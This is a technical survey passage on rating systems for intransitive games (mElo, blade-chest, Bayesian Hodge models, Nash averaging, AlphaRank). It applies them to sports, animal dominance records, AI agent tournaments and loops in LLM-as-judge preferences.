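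After a game, the ratings change as in Elo. If e is the result minus the forecast, the points change as follows, using the coordinates from before the game:

| Coordinate | Change |
|---|---|
| x_i | + k e y_j |
| y_i | − k e x_j |
| x_j | − k e y_i |
| y_j | + k e x_i |

Here k sets the step size. A win moves the winner towards the point a quarter turn clockwise from the loser, where the winner's advantage would be largest. Like the Elo update, this small step makes the observed result more probable. Games with more complicated matchups need more planes, and each plane adds two numbers per player and another term of the same form.

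Balduzzi and colleagues compared Elo with this version on the results of eight Go programs, seven variants of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. The typical error in a pairing's forecast fell from about 11 percentage points to 5. The clearest improvement was among three programs whose results formed a loop:

| Pairing | Observed | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
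| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gets the favourite wrong in two of the three pairings, while mElo gets all three right. But both models were scored on the results they were fitted to, so this comparison measures fit, not forecasting. Elo describes the 28 pairings among the eight programs with 7 independent numbers and mElo uses 18, so mElo was bound to fit better. The loop also depends on Zen's 60% win rate, and it takes about 190 games to establish an advantage of that size.

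### Why the updates can go wrong

Hamilton and colleagues wrote their 2026 guide in response to mElo's poor forecasting record, which they attribute to incorrect use and to faults in the original update.

The main fault of mElo is a feedback loop in its updates. An Elo rating can move by at most K points in one game, but a player's mElo vector moves by an amount proportional to the length of the opponent's vector. Vectors can therefore grow without limit or shrink to zero.

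Hamilton and colleagues illustrate the shrinking with two players, each represented by a point in the plane, with no rating. The first starts at (0.1, 0), the second at (0, 0.1), and the first wins 60% of their games. The points stay on their own axes at an equal distance s from the origin, and the first player's forecast chance of winning is σ(s²). While s is small, a win for the first player multiplies s by about 1 + k/2 and a loss by about 1 − k/2. With k = 0.9, six wins and four losses multiply s by 1.45⁶ × 0.55⁴, or 0.85. The distance shrinks by about 15% every ten games, and the forecast settles at 50% although the true chance is 60%.

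With that k, the vectors grow only if the first player wins more than about 62% of the games. With k = 0.1 the threshold is 51%, so smaller steps make the problem much milder. Balduzzi and colleagues' published code uses k = 1, which gives a threshold of 63%. At k = 1, a single win by a player given a 30% chance also moves each player's vector by 70% of the length of the opponent's vector.

The example shows how the vectors can fail, but the original mElo would not necessarily forecast this pairing badly, because the players' ratings would capture the 60% advantage even if the vectors collapsed. Poor forecasts are a greater risk in a cycle, where ratings alone can't represent the players' advantages.

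Hamilton and colleagues propose dividing both players' steps by

√(x_i² + y_i² + x_j² + y_j²)

The two steps together then have length k times the forecast error, whatever the lengths of the vectors, and still point in the direction that makes the result more probable.

mElo's results also depend on its starting values. Elo can give every newcomer the same rating, but if every player's mElo point starts at the origin, no point ever moves, because each step is a multiple of the opponent's coordinates. Starting all players at the same point away from the origin works with a single plane. With several planes, it confines the players to one two-dimensional slice, so a model with eight numbers per player can represent no more than a model with two. Hamilton and colleagues recommend random starting points, which avoid this with probability one. Two analysts will then get different results from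 the same games unless they use the same random numbers.

### What the vectors mean

Even without the random start, the vectors would not be unique. Rotating all the points by the same angle changes no forecast. With one plane, doubling every x and halving every y also changes no forecast, because x_i y_j − y_i x_j stays the same. Fixing the average rating removes Elo's simpler ambiguity, but Hamilton and colleagues report that no such rule can work for mElo without changing every player's vector after each game. Analysts should therefore compare two mElo fits by their forecasts, because the coordinates may differ even when the forecasts agree.

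The vectors can also encode an ordinary ranking, so they are easy to misread as the cyclic part of the game. If every player has the same rating and player i's vector is (s_i, 1), the added term is s_i × 1 − 1 × s_j, or s_i − s_j, which is an ordinary rating difference. The vectors then contain a perfect ranking and no cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues' mathematical version rules this out by requiring each coordinate to sum to zero over the players, but their published code does not enforce this requirement.

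Hamilton and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by dropping the separate ratings and using only the vectors. The drawback is that the ranking then takes up one plane.

An analyst who keeps the ratings can separate the transitive and cyclic parts after the fit. Let (a, b) be the average of all the points. Subtracting it from every point and adding x_i b − y_i a to player i's rating leaves every forecast unchanged. Each player's vector terms then sum to zero over all opponents, so they are exactly the cyclic component from the Hodge decomposition. With the points (s_i, 1), this step moves the whole ranking into the ratings and reduces the vector terms to zero.

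Missing games are a bigger problem for mElo than for Elo. Each result pushes a player's vector in some direction, and the results determine the vector only if these directions surround the origin. An Elo rating can only move up or down, so one win and one loss against rated opponents are enough to determine it. A vector of two numbers needs results in at least three directions, and a vector of eight needs at least nine.

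Hamilton and colleagues give an example in which each player has a vector of two numbers. A newcomer who has beaten all three of its opponents could still have a vector of any length, but a single loss to the middle opponent determines the vector. They also show that when four players meet only in a ring, so that each has two opponents, the win probabilities for the missing pairings can remain undetermined. They therefore advise analysts to check first whether the list of games determines every forecast, and to proceed only if it does.

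### Does this explain the poor forecasts?

The guide's tests are small simulations. In the largest, three players formed a cycle in which each favourite won 80% of the time, and they played 4,000 games between randomly chosen pairs. The repaired mElo started with badly wrong forecasts, which improved for about 1,000 games and then fluctuated around the true probabilities. The final vectors implied that the favourites would win between about 79% and 82% of the time. So the repaired update can learn a cycle, but each pair met more than 1,300 times, and a plain win rate for each pair would have been at least as accurate.

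Hamilton and colleagues did not test the repaired version on real games or compare its forecasts with Elo's, so their explanation for mElo's poor record is still a hypothesis. Tang and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its lowest loss, which should have ruled out the most unstable step sizes. In their tests, mElo also overtook Elo when players had thousands of games each, as expected if the main problem were the number of parameters. The guide itself says that mElo needs more data than Elo.

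The repair could still help when records are sparse. With the original update, points that start near the origin move slowly at first, so a newcomer's matchup effects take many games to appear. Running both updates on Tang and colleagues' eight records would show how much of the gap comes from the update and how much from the extra parameters.

### Blades and chests

Statisticians added matchup effects to Bradley-Terry well before mElo. Causeur and Husson published a two-dimensional extension in 2005. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, note that the number of parameters in this extension grows with the square of the number of players. That makes the model hard to estimate unless every pair meets often.

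The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims published in 2016, needs far fewer numbers when there are many players. It gives each player a rating, a "blade" vector b for attack and a "chest" vector c for weak spots. A player has an advantage when its blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from its own chest. In the version based on distances, the matchup effect is

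m_ij = |b_j − c_i|² − |b_i − c_j|²

Rock-paper-scissors fits if rock's blade is at scissors' chest, scissors' blade is at paper's chest, and paper's blade is at rock's chest. The other version uses products:

m_ij = b_i · c_j − b_j · c_i

If the blade and chest are single numbers, the cyclic term is the mElo term, with the blade as x and the chest as y. Longer vectors correspond to mElo with more planes. Multiplying out the squares shows that the distance version equals twice the product version plus a difference between two ratings. The model's existing ratings can include that difference, so both versions can represent the same games and differ only in how they behave during fitting.

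Chen and Joachims search for a single set of parameters, with a penalty on large values. As with mElo, the search may miss the best fit. Their model also gives no probability that a particular loop is real, so an analyst would have to refit it to many resampled records to see whether the loop persists.

### Grouping matchups in baseball

Spearing and colleagues instead let many pairs share the same matchup effect. Each pair's effect is either zero or one of a few positive or negative levels. Their model also groups teams into a few strength levels. The data determine how many levels there are and which pairs belong to each.

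The model fixes the matchup effects of one reference player at zero so that the parameter values are unique. In the running example with A as the reference, the ratings are 0 for A, −0.85 for B and 0.85 for C, which reproduces A's two pairings. The remaining effect, for B against C, is 2.54, the sum of the log-odds around the loop, so the cycle appears to belong to one pairing. Spearing and colleagues correct for this by reporting how far each fitted chance departs from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. In the example, that difference is 0.85 in log-odds for all three pairings.

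They applied the model to American League baseball from 2010 to 2018. Each season had 14 or 15 teams. Teams in the same division played each other about 20 times, and other pairs met 5 to 7 times. For each season, they fitted the models to a random 70% of the games and scored them on the other 30%, repeating this for 100 splits. Another model in the table is a majority-vote model, in which each team has several skills and a team wins by coming out ahead on most of them. The table gives the average improvement in log loss over a constant 50% forecast, in thousandths, and the lowest and highest seasonal figures.

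| Model | Average over nine seasons | Lowest and highest season |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 17 | 5 and 46 |
| Blade-chest | 21 | 9 and 48 |
| Majority vote | 22 | 9 and 51 |
| Spearing and colleagues | 47 | 34 and 73 |

Their model did best in every season, and its total improvement was 2.8 times that of Bradley-Terry. Blade-chest was only slightly better than Bradley-Terry, and its scores varied much more from split to split.

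A gain of 0.030 over Bradley-Terry is surprisingly large for records with so few games per pair. Grouping teams of similar strength reduces the noise in the ratings, but this could account for only about 0.009. Most pairs have only 4 to 14 games, so by a rough calculation the rest would require typical matchup effects of around 15 percentage points, or about 0.6 in log-odds. Spearing and colleagues single out Baltimore's advantage over Tampa Bay in 2018 as large, but estimate it at only 0.78. Baltimore was ranked lower but won 11 of their 19 games.

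The random split may be one contributor. Baseball teams usually meet in series over a few days, so a random split can put games from the same series into both the fitting and test sets. The fitted matchup effects could then reflect a temporary condition, such as a pitcher's absence that week. Fitting the model to the first part of each season and scoring it on the rest would show whether the effects last.

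The model measures uncertainty by assigning probabilities to different numbers of matchup levels. For 2018, the prior probability of plain Bradley-Terry, which has no matchup levels, was 14%. Its posterior probability was essentially zero, and the most probable number of levels was one. Spearing and colleagues describe this as strong evidence of intransitivity, but they define intransitivity as any departure from Bradley-Terry, so the result shows only that an additive model does not fit the baseball results.

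Their ranking handles an uneven schedule better than Bradley-Terry does because it orders teams by their average chance of winning against every other team, counting each opponent once. Tampa Bay met Baltimore far more often than it met Kansas City, so Bradley-Terry gave more weight to its poor record against Baltimore than to its good record against Kansas City. The new ranking moved Tampa Bay from sixth to fifth. However, if two teams never meet, the model cannot estimate their matchup effect, whereas blade-chest can infer one from their games against other opponents.

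### Limiting the total strength of the matchups

Vector models require the modeler to choose the number of planes in advance. Any table of log-odds is a sum of discs, each with its own strength. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, instead allow as many discs as necessary but limit the sum of their strengths, choosing the limit by testing forecasts on a separate set of games. Their model has no separate ratings because a disc can also represent a ranking. The fitting problem has no false maximum, so the search always reaches the best fit.

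They also prove that the average squared error of the estimated chances is at most proportional to the limit divided by the square root of the typical number of opponents per player. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many opponents per player. No other method can improve on this rate in general.

Lee and Chen compared their model with Bradley-Terry on two sets of results, one from professional StarCraft II and the other from professional men's tennis between 2000 and 2018. They held back 30% of the games for testing.

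| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players used for fitting | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Winners predicted, Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Winners predicted, Lee and Chen | 76.6% | 65.2% |

The new model correctly predicted about one more winner in every 19 StarCraft II games, but did slightly worse in tennis. Lee and Chen suggest this is because StarCraft II players can choose among many kinds of units and strategies, while professional tennis players can't succeed with an obvious weakness.

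Their model also ignores the dates of the games, so changes in skill could look like matchup effects. Unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, a matchup term can capture the fact that one player met another when the first was at its peak. On Tang and colleagues' StarCraft record, where the ratings could follow changes in form, mElo did worse than Elo. The two studies used different records, but the contrast suggests that changing skill could account for some of the gain.

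Lee and Chen also report that, in their fitted model, 70% of all groups of three StarCraft II players violate strong stochastic transitivity. A group can violate this condition without being a cycle, so many of these groups may not be cycles. The share would be even higher, at 75%, if the log-odds in every pairing were independent random numbers. A quarter of the groups would then be cycles, and another half would violate the condition without a cycle. Since 98% of the pairs had never met, many of the fitted win probabilities may be little better than guesses.

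The model gives a single estimate of each win probability, with no measure of uncertainty, so we cannot tell from it which of the many apparent loops are real. Lee and Chen leave this problem to future work.

### The probability that a cycle exists

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, estimate that uncertainty directly. Their matchup effects come from groups of three players. Each group has a number Φ that strengthens or weakens a loop through its three members, and the effect for a pair is the sum over every possible third player:

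m_ij = Σ_k Φ_ijk

Effects built this way sum to zero for each player, so they contain only the cyclic component and the ratings contain the rest. Ten players form 120 groups of three, but only 36 of the numbers assigned to those groups are independent. The model's prior pulls most of these towards zero but lets a few stay large if the results support them. The model can also include known facts about each pair, such as whether two animals are mates.

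The fitting procedure produces thousands of complete tables of log-odds, each plausible given the results. Okahara and colleagues check each table for a cycle and use the share that contain one as the estimated probability that the game is cyclic. A table with a consistent ranking counts as transitive even if its matchup effects are large.

In simulations with 10 players and 20 games per pair, Bradley-Terry's 95% intervals contained the true log-odds 36% of the time, compared with 67% for Spearing and colleagues' model and 92% for the new model. Fitting the new model took about a second instead of more than ten minutes. However, the game results were simulated from the new model, which gave it an advantage. The percentages also measure how well each model recovers known log-odds, so they don't show how much better the new model would forecast new games.

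Okahara and colleagues then used two records of animals competing for dominance. One covers 10,693 fights, about 238 per pair, among five male and five female canaries that Shoemaker observed from June 1936 to March 1937. Every table drawn from the fitted model contained a cycle, so the estimated probability of a cycle was 1. The cyclic component accounted for 43% of the sum of squared log-odds.

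Sex and mating explained only about a third of the cyclic component, compared with 82% of the ranking component. Males generally beat females, with an estimated advantage of 1.77 in log-odds, or an 85% chance of winning. Between mates, this advantage disappeared, and the female was a slight favourite at about 54%. These two effects alone can produce a loop of four, in which a female beats her mate, who beats another female, who beats her own mate, who beats the first female. The fitted model also contained a loop of three, in which a female beat her mate, he beat another male, and that male beat her.

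The other record has 503 interactions among nine guanacos, relatives of the llama, or about 14 per pair. The estimated probability of a cycle was 0.37. With so few interactions, this figure depends heavily on the prior, and a cycle counts even if one of its favourites wins only 51% of the time. Okahara and colleagues therefore also report a partial ranking, limited to what the results support. The male guanaco clearly ranked last, but the order of the middle females depended on the prior. At the strictest setting, the canaries could not be ranked at all, although many pairs had a clear favourite.

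Even a probability of 1 depends on the assumption that each pair's chances stayed the same. The fights took place over ten months, and Shoemaker observed that females tended to dominate their mates during the breeding season. If dominance changed with the season, the combined record could contain a loop that did not exist on any single date. Okahara and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot identify when such a change happened and may attribute some of the change to the cyclic component.

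## Ratings of AI agents and language models in current use

Unlike the canaries, saved AI agents do not change between games, so evaluators can look for cycles without allowing for changes in skill. Even so, recent evaluations mostly rank agents by a single number.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which language models play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles. In chess, each pair of models plays 40 games, and the results are used to fit Bradley-Terry ratings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Gemini 3 Flash Preview by 28 points and the next model, o3, by 316. Forty games per pair would reliably reveal a loop only if each favourite won about 75% of the time, so they are too few to show whether closely matched models form one. In poker, each model's score is its average winnings over 20,000 hands against every opponent.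 This average can hide a loop just as a rating does.

*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) proposes an arena in which two agents carry out the same computer task side by side, and a user picks the better result without knowing which agent produced it. The leaderboard refits Bradley-Terry to all the votes at short intervals. The matchmaker gives priority to pairs whose outcome is uncertain under the current ratings, because those votes are the most informative. The schedule therefore depends on the ratings, and in the running example such a schedule could keep any of three wrong rankings in place. Kovuru and Jannu illustrate the design with invented votes and simulations, so there are no real results to check for cycles.

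Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, had AI agents write programs for 12 games and gave each program an Elo rating against a fixed pool of human-written programs. Using the same pool for every AI-written program in a game removes one source of distortion, but the AI-written programs never play each other. In the game AquaWar, programs from two AI models finished with the same rating, 1552.5, but one might still win most games between them.

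### Fifty card-playing agents

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) counted intransitive loops among agents trained to play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens. A player who draws the one exploding card without a card to defuse it loses, and neither player sees the other's hand. Ananda Kumar trained the agents with five recipes, which differ in the agents they first copy and the opponents they practise against, and kept ten saved versions from each. These 50 agents played a round robin with 500 games in each of the 1,225 pairings. The top 20 then played a playoff round robin with 2,000 games per pairing. The agents took turns moving first because the first mover wins about 63% of games.

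Ananda Kumar ranked the agents by Bradley-Terry rating and by matches won. An agent won a match if it won more than half of its games against an opponent. Since every pair played equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of total games won. Different agents led the two rankings, and they came from recipes that Ananda Kumar describes as producing specialists and generalists.

| | Specialist | Generalist |
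|---|---|---|
| Games won, 50 agents | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Matches won and lost, 50 agents | 38–11 | 47–2 |
| Best and worst pairing, 50 agents | 76% and 37% | 70% and 49% |
| Games won, playoff | 53.9% | 54.5% |
| Matches won and lost, playoff | 8–11 | 19–0 |

The two orders can differ without any cycle because Bradley-Terry gives more credit for a large win, while the match record counts every win equally. Ananda Kumar gives the example of an agent that wins two matches 70–30 and loses two 45–55, winning 57.5% of its games but only half its matches. Another agent wins three matches 52–48 and loses one 48–52, winning 51% of its games and three-quarters of its matches. The two orders also differ in the earlier three-player transitive game that Elo misranked. A disc rating could describe the specialist as a very consistent player of middling strength, which doesn't require a cycle either.

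The results show that the game isn't additive. The specialist won 1.5 percentage points more games than the generalist in the full field, but 0.6 points fewer after the 30 weakest agents left. In an additive game, only luck could reverse their order, and this 2.1-point change is more than three times its standard error.

The agents' results against language models are also hard to fit on one scale. The two models that Ananda Kumar tested won 10.5% and 13.3% of their games against the 20 playoff agents. The three agents that beat the models most often finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff by matches won. These results can't create a loop, because every playoff agent beat both models. But they show that a high rating among the trained agents poorly predicts results against opponents outside that group.

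### Are the card-game loops real?

In the first tournament, about 170 of the 1,140 groups of three among the top 20 agents (15%) formed a loop. Ananda Kumar gives no estimate of how many would arise by luck. In 26 of the 190 pairings among these agents, the lower-rated agent won by a statistically clear margin. If the Bradley-Terry model were right, luck would produce fewer than five such pairings on average. These upsets alone don't show intransitivity, though, because Bradley-Terry can also get the favourite wrong in a transitive game.

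The playoff's published win totals give a second loop count, which is 105, or 9% of the groups of three agents. Coin flips would produce 285 on average. If the game were additive, luck would produce only about 16, by a rough calculation from the agents' overall win rates. The underlying game might still be transitive, with many nearly even pairings in which the weaker agent won by chance.

The win totals also show where the loops are. The top three agents had records of 19–0, 18–1 and 17–2, so they lost only to each other and belong to no loop. The next two each lost four matches, three of them to the top three. The winner of the match between these two must have taken its fourth loss from a lower agent, which the loser had beaten. Those three agents form a loop, but the totals don't show how narrow the margins were.

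The two tournaments together allow a much better test, because the same saved agents played new games in the playoff. As with the chess bins, an analyst could check whether loops from the first tournament reappear in the same direction more often than one time in eight, the rate expected by chance if the agents were equally strong. With 2,000 games per pairing, a loop chosen in advance would usually be clear if each favourite won about 54% of the time. The 11 matches the specialist lost were about this close, as it won 46.1% of those games on average. Ananda Kumar has released the agents and the code, so other researchers could also replay the most suspicious loops.

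### Nash averaging and copies of an agent

Nine of the 20 playoff agents are saved versions from a single training run, so many of them probably play alike. Near-copies affect the ratings by changing the average opponent. Suppose an exact copy of A joins A, B and C in the running example, and all pairs meet equally often. C now usually beats two of its three opponents and B usually loses to two of its three, so Bradley-Terry rates C 70 points above B, even though B beats C 70% of the time.

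Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to avoid this problem. It rates each agent by its average result against the equilibrium mixture that defines the top group in Nash clustering. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory, extended to a wider range of games.

In the running example, the mixture contains a third of each player, and all three average 50% against it. If a copy of A joins, A and the copy share A's third, so the mixture plays the same way and no rating changes. According to *Deviation Ratings*, this property lets evaluators include all their data without removing duplicates.

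Nash averaging alone doesn't reveal a cycle, since three equal players also get equal ratings. It can discard a lot of information, too. In the playoff, the generalist beat every other agent, so it would make up the whole mixture, and every other agent's rating would depend only on its results against the generalist.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, found that Nash averaging performed poorly in practice. They measured how quickly different methods recover a ranking as results arrive, using an error score from 0 to 1 for picking and ordering the top three. On data from eight players of 57 Atari games, the average error was 0.24 for Nash averaging, 0.033 for Elo refitted to all results, and 0.019 for the newer Soft Condorcet Optimization. In this version of Nash averaging, agents play against tasks, and the equilibrium gives the most weight to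 tasks on which the agents do badly, even though those tasks can be unrepresentative.

Elo's good result is weak evidence about cycles, because the experiment tested how well methods recovered a single ranking. The simulated tasks varied around a true ranking, and the target for the Atari games was the ranking that agreed best with all 57 games.

Repeated prompts can distort language-model ratings in the same way as copied agents. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts chosen to count against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Elo ratings became steadily more skewed with more copies, while equilibrium-based ratings changed much less.

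### AlphaRank and self-evolving agents

AlphaRank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, models a population whose members occasionally switch agents. They are more likely to switch to an agent that does better against the current opposition, and a parameter sets how strongly they prefer better results. AlphaRank scores each agent by the long-run share of time the population spends on it. If one agent beats all the others and the preference is strong, its share is close to 100%. In the running example, each of the three players gets a third. Three exactly equal players would also get a third each, so an analyst has to check which switches improve results to tell the two cases apart.

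Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, used AlphaRank alongside Elo because Elo cannot represent intransitive loops. Bailey gave language models roles, such as economist or environmental scientist, and had them discuss carbon markets over 45 rounds. Some versions had a memory, some could search the web, and some could also rewrite parts of their own instructions between rounds. Different versions of the same role then answered the same questions, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer. Human judges agreed with GPT-4.1 in 80% of a sample of these comparisons.

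Bailey also fitted a Bradley-Terry model with draws and wrote that it preserves loops. However, the model cannot represent a loop because it gives each version a single ability, s. For versions i and j in the same context, the odds that i wins rather than loses are e^(s_i − s_j).

The three methods mostly agreed. In all three tournaments, the version with every feature had the highest Elo rating and the highest fitted ability, and no version had a larger AlphaRank share. The second tournament, among versions of OpenAI's o4-mini, had the most divided AlphaRank shares:

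| Version | Elo | Ability | AlphaRank share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, web or rewriting | 1094 | −0.97 | 0% |
| Memory | 1170 | −0.37 | 25% |
| Memory and web | 1204 | −0.44 | 2% |
| Memory and rewriting | 1234 | −0.09 | 26% |
| Memory, rewriting and web | 1278 | 0 | 47% |

In the other two tournaments, two versions each had a 50% share. According to Bailey's guide to interpreting AlphaRank, divided shares indicate loops or specialised niches, but the account of the results describes the two versions as co-dominant and doesn't mention a loop. Two versions can't form a loop on their own, so an even split more likely reflects a close record between them or a quirk of the calculation.

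The shares in the second tournament could fit a loop, but there were too few contests to tell. Bailey reports 1,000 contests per tournament in the text and 800 in the results table, which is 80 to 100 for each of the ten pairings. That is enough to detect a loop reliably only if each favourite won about two-thirds of the time.

### Loops in a machine judge's choices

Many language-model evaluations use another model as the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such judges' preferences form cycles. The researchers used answers from 20 models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. The judges were two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged its preferences across the two orders.

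They chose four groups of three models, with different gaps in quality, and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences formed a loop:

| Gaps between neighbouring models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Both small | 8.4% | 20.9% |

A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce loops on 25% of instructions, so the weaker judge did little better than guessing. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the answers changed the weaker judge's preference in at least one of the three comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but it still produced some loops on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model's criteria may shift between comparisons when the answers are similar in quality. Asking a judge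 to reason step by step reduced its bias towards one position but produced more loops, as did allowing ties.

The loops disappeared when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, and none of the 1,140 groups of three models formed one. A few loops appeared when they instead made a single call per comparison with the answers in random order.

The averaged results may still not have been additive. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models compared, won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If the results were additive, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. If each instruction counted as one independent game, that gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The averaged preferences are probably less noisy than single wins and losses, so the evidence may be somewhat stronger than that.

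AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as that opponent, and only 20% of models kept the same place in every ranking. If the game were strongly transitive and the win rates exact, the order would never change. Some of the changes must be noise, because the standard error of a win rate over 805 instructions can reach 1.8 percentage points.

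They recommend a round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit instead. Judged against a leaderboard based on human votes, and after a correction for answer length, this reduced the number of misordered pairs from 17 to 13 out of 190. Bradley-Terry cannot represent a cycle, so the improvement may come from using many more comparisons. Human votes might form cycles that machine judges don't, but in the arena record discussed earlier, mElo's forecasts were no better than plain Elo's.

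### Cycles from a mixture of users or tasks

A cycle among language models does not require any individual user to be inconsistent. Suppose that a third of an arena's votes come from each of three groups, whose members all agree:

| Group | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | A | B | C |
| Writers | B | C | A |
| Mathematicians | C | A | B |

Combined votes can form a cycle even when each group of voters ranks the models consistently. If programmers, mathematicians and writers each cast a third of the votes, and all the programmers and mathematicians prefer model A to model B, then A beats B with two-thirds of the votes. B can beat C by the same margin with the votes of programmers and writers, and C can beat A with the votes of writers and mathematicians. If programmers instead cast 60% of the votes and the other groups 20% each, A beats B with 80% of the votes, B beats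 C with 80%, and A beats C with 60%, so the cycle disappears although the models have not changed. An analyst can check for this effect by fitting ratings separately for each group or type of task.

Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. If three voters each rank three options at random, the majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) extends this figure to n options by dividing them into separate groups of three, which gives a chance of at least 1 − (17/18)^(n/3) that some cycle exists, with n/3 rounded down. For 30 options, the lower bound is 44%. Real users agree about many models, so the chance in an arena could be much lower.

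*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles in benchmark results by treating six performance measures, including accuracy, running time and length of output, as voters. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, the researchers took three measures at a time and had each one vote on every pair of models. They found a cycle in 51 subjects, but they tried 20 combinations of measures per subject and counted a subject if any combination produced a cycle, which makes the result less striking. The cycles also reflect trade-offs between speed, length and accuracy, and don't show that models would beat one another in a loop in head-to-head votes.

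The same effect can occur within a single model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines a language model's repeated choices between pairs of items. Even if each choice follows one of several consistent orderings, the combined choices can form loops. Fitting several orderings at once, instead of a single ranking, can recover the preferences behind those loops.
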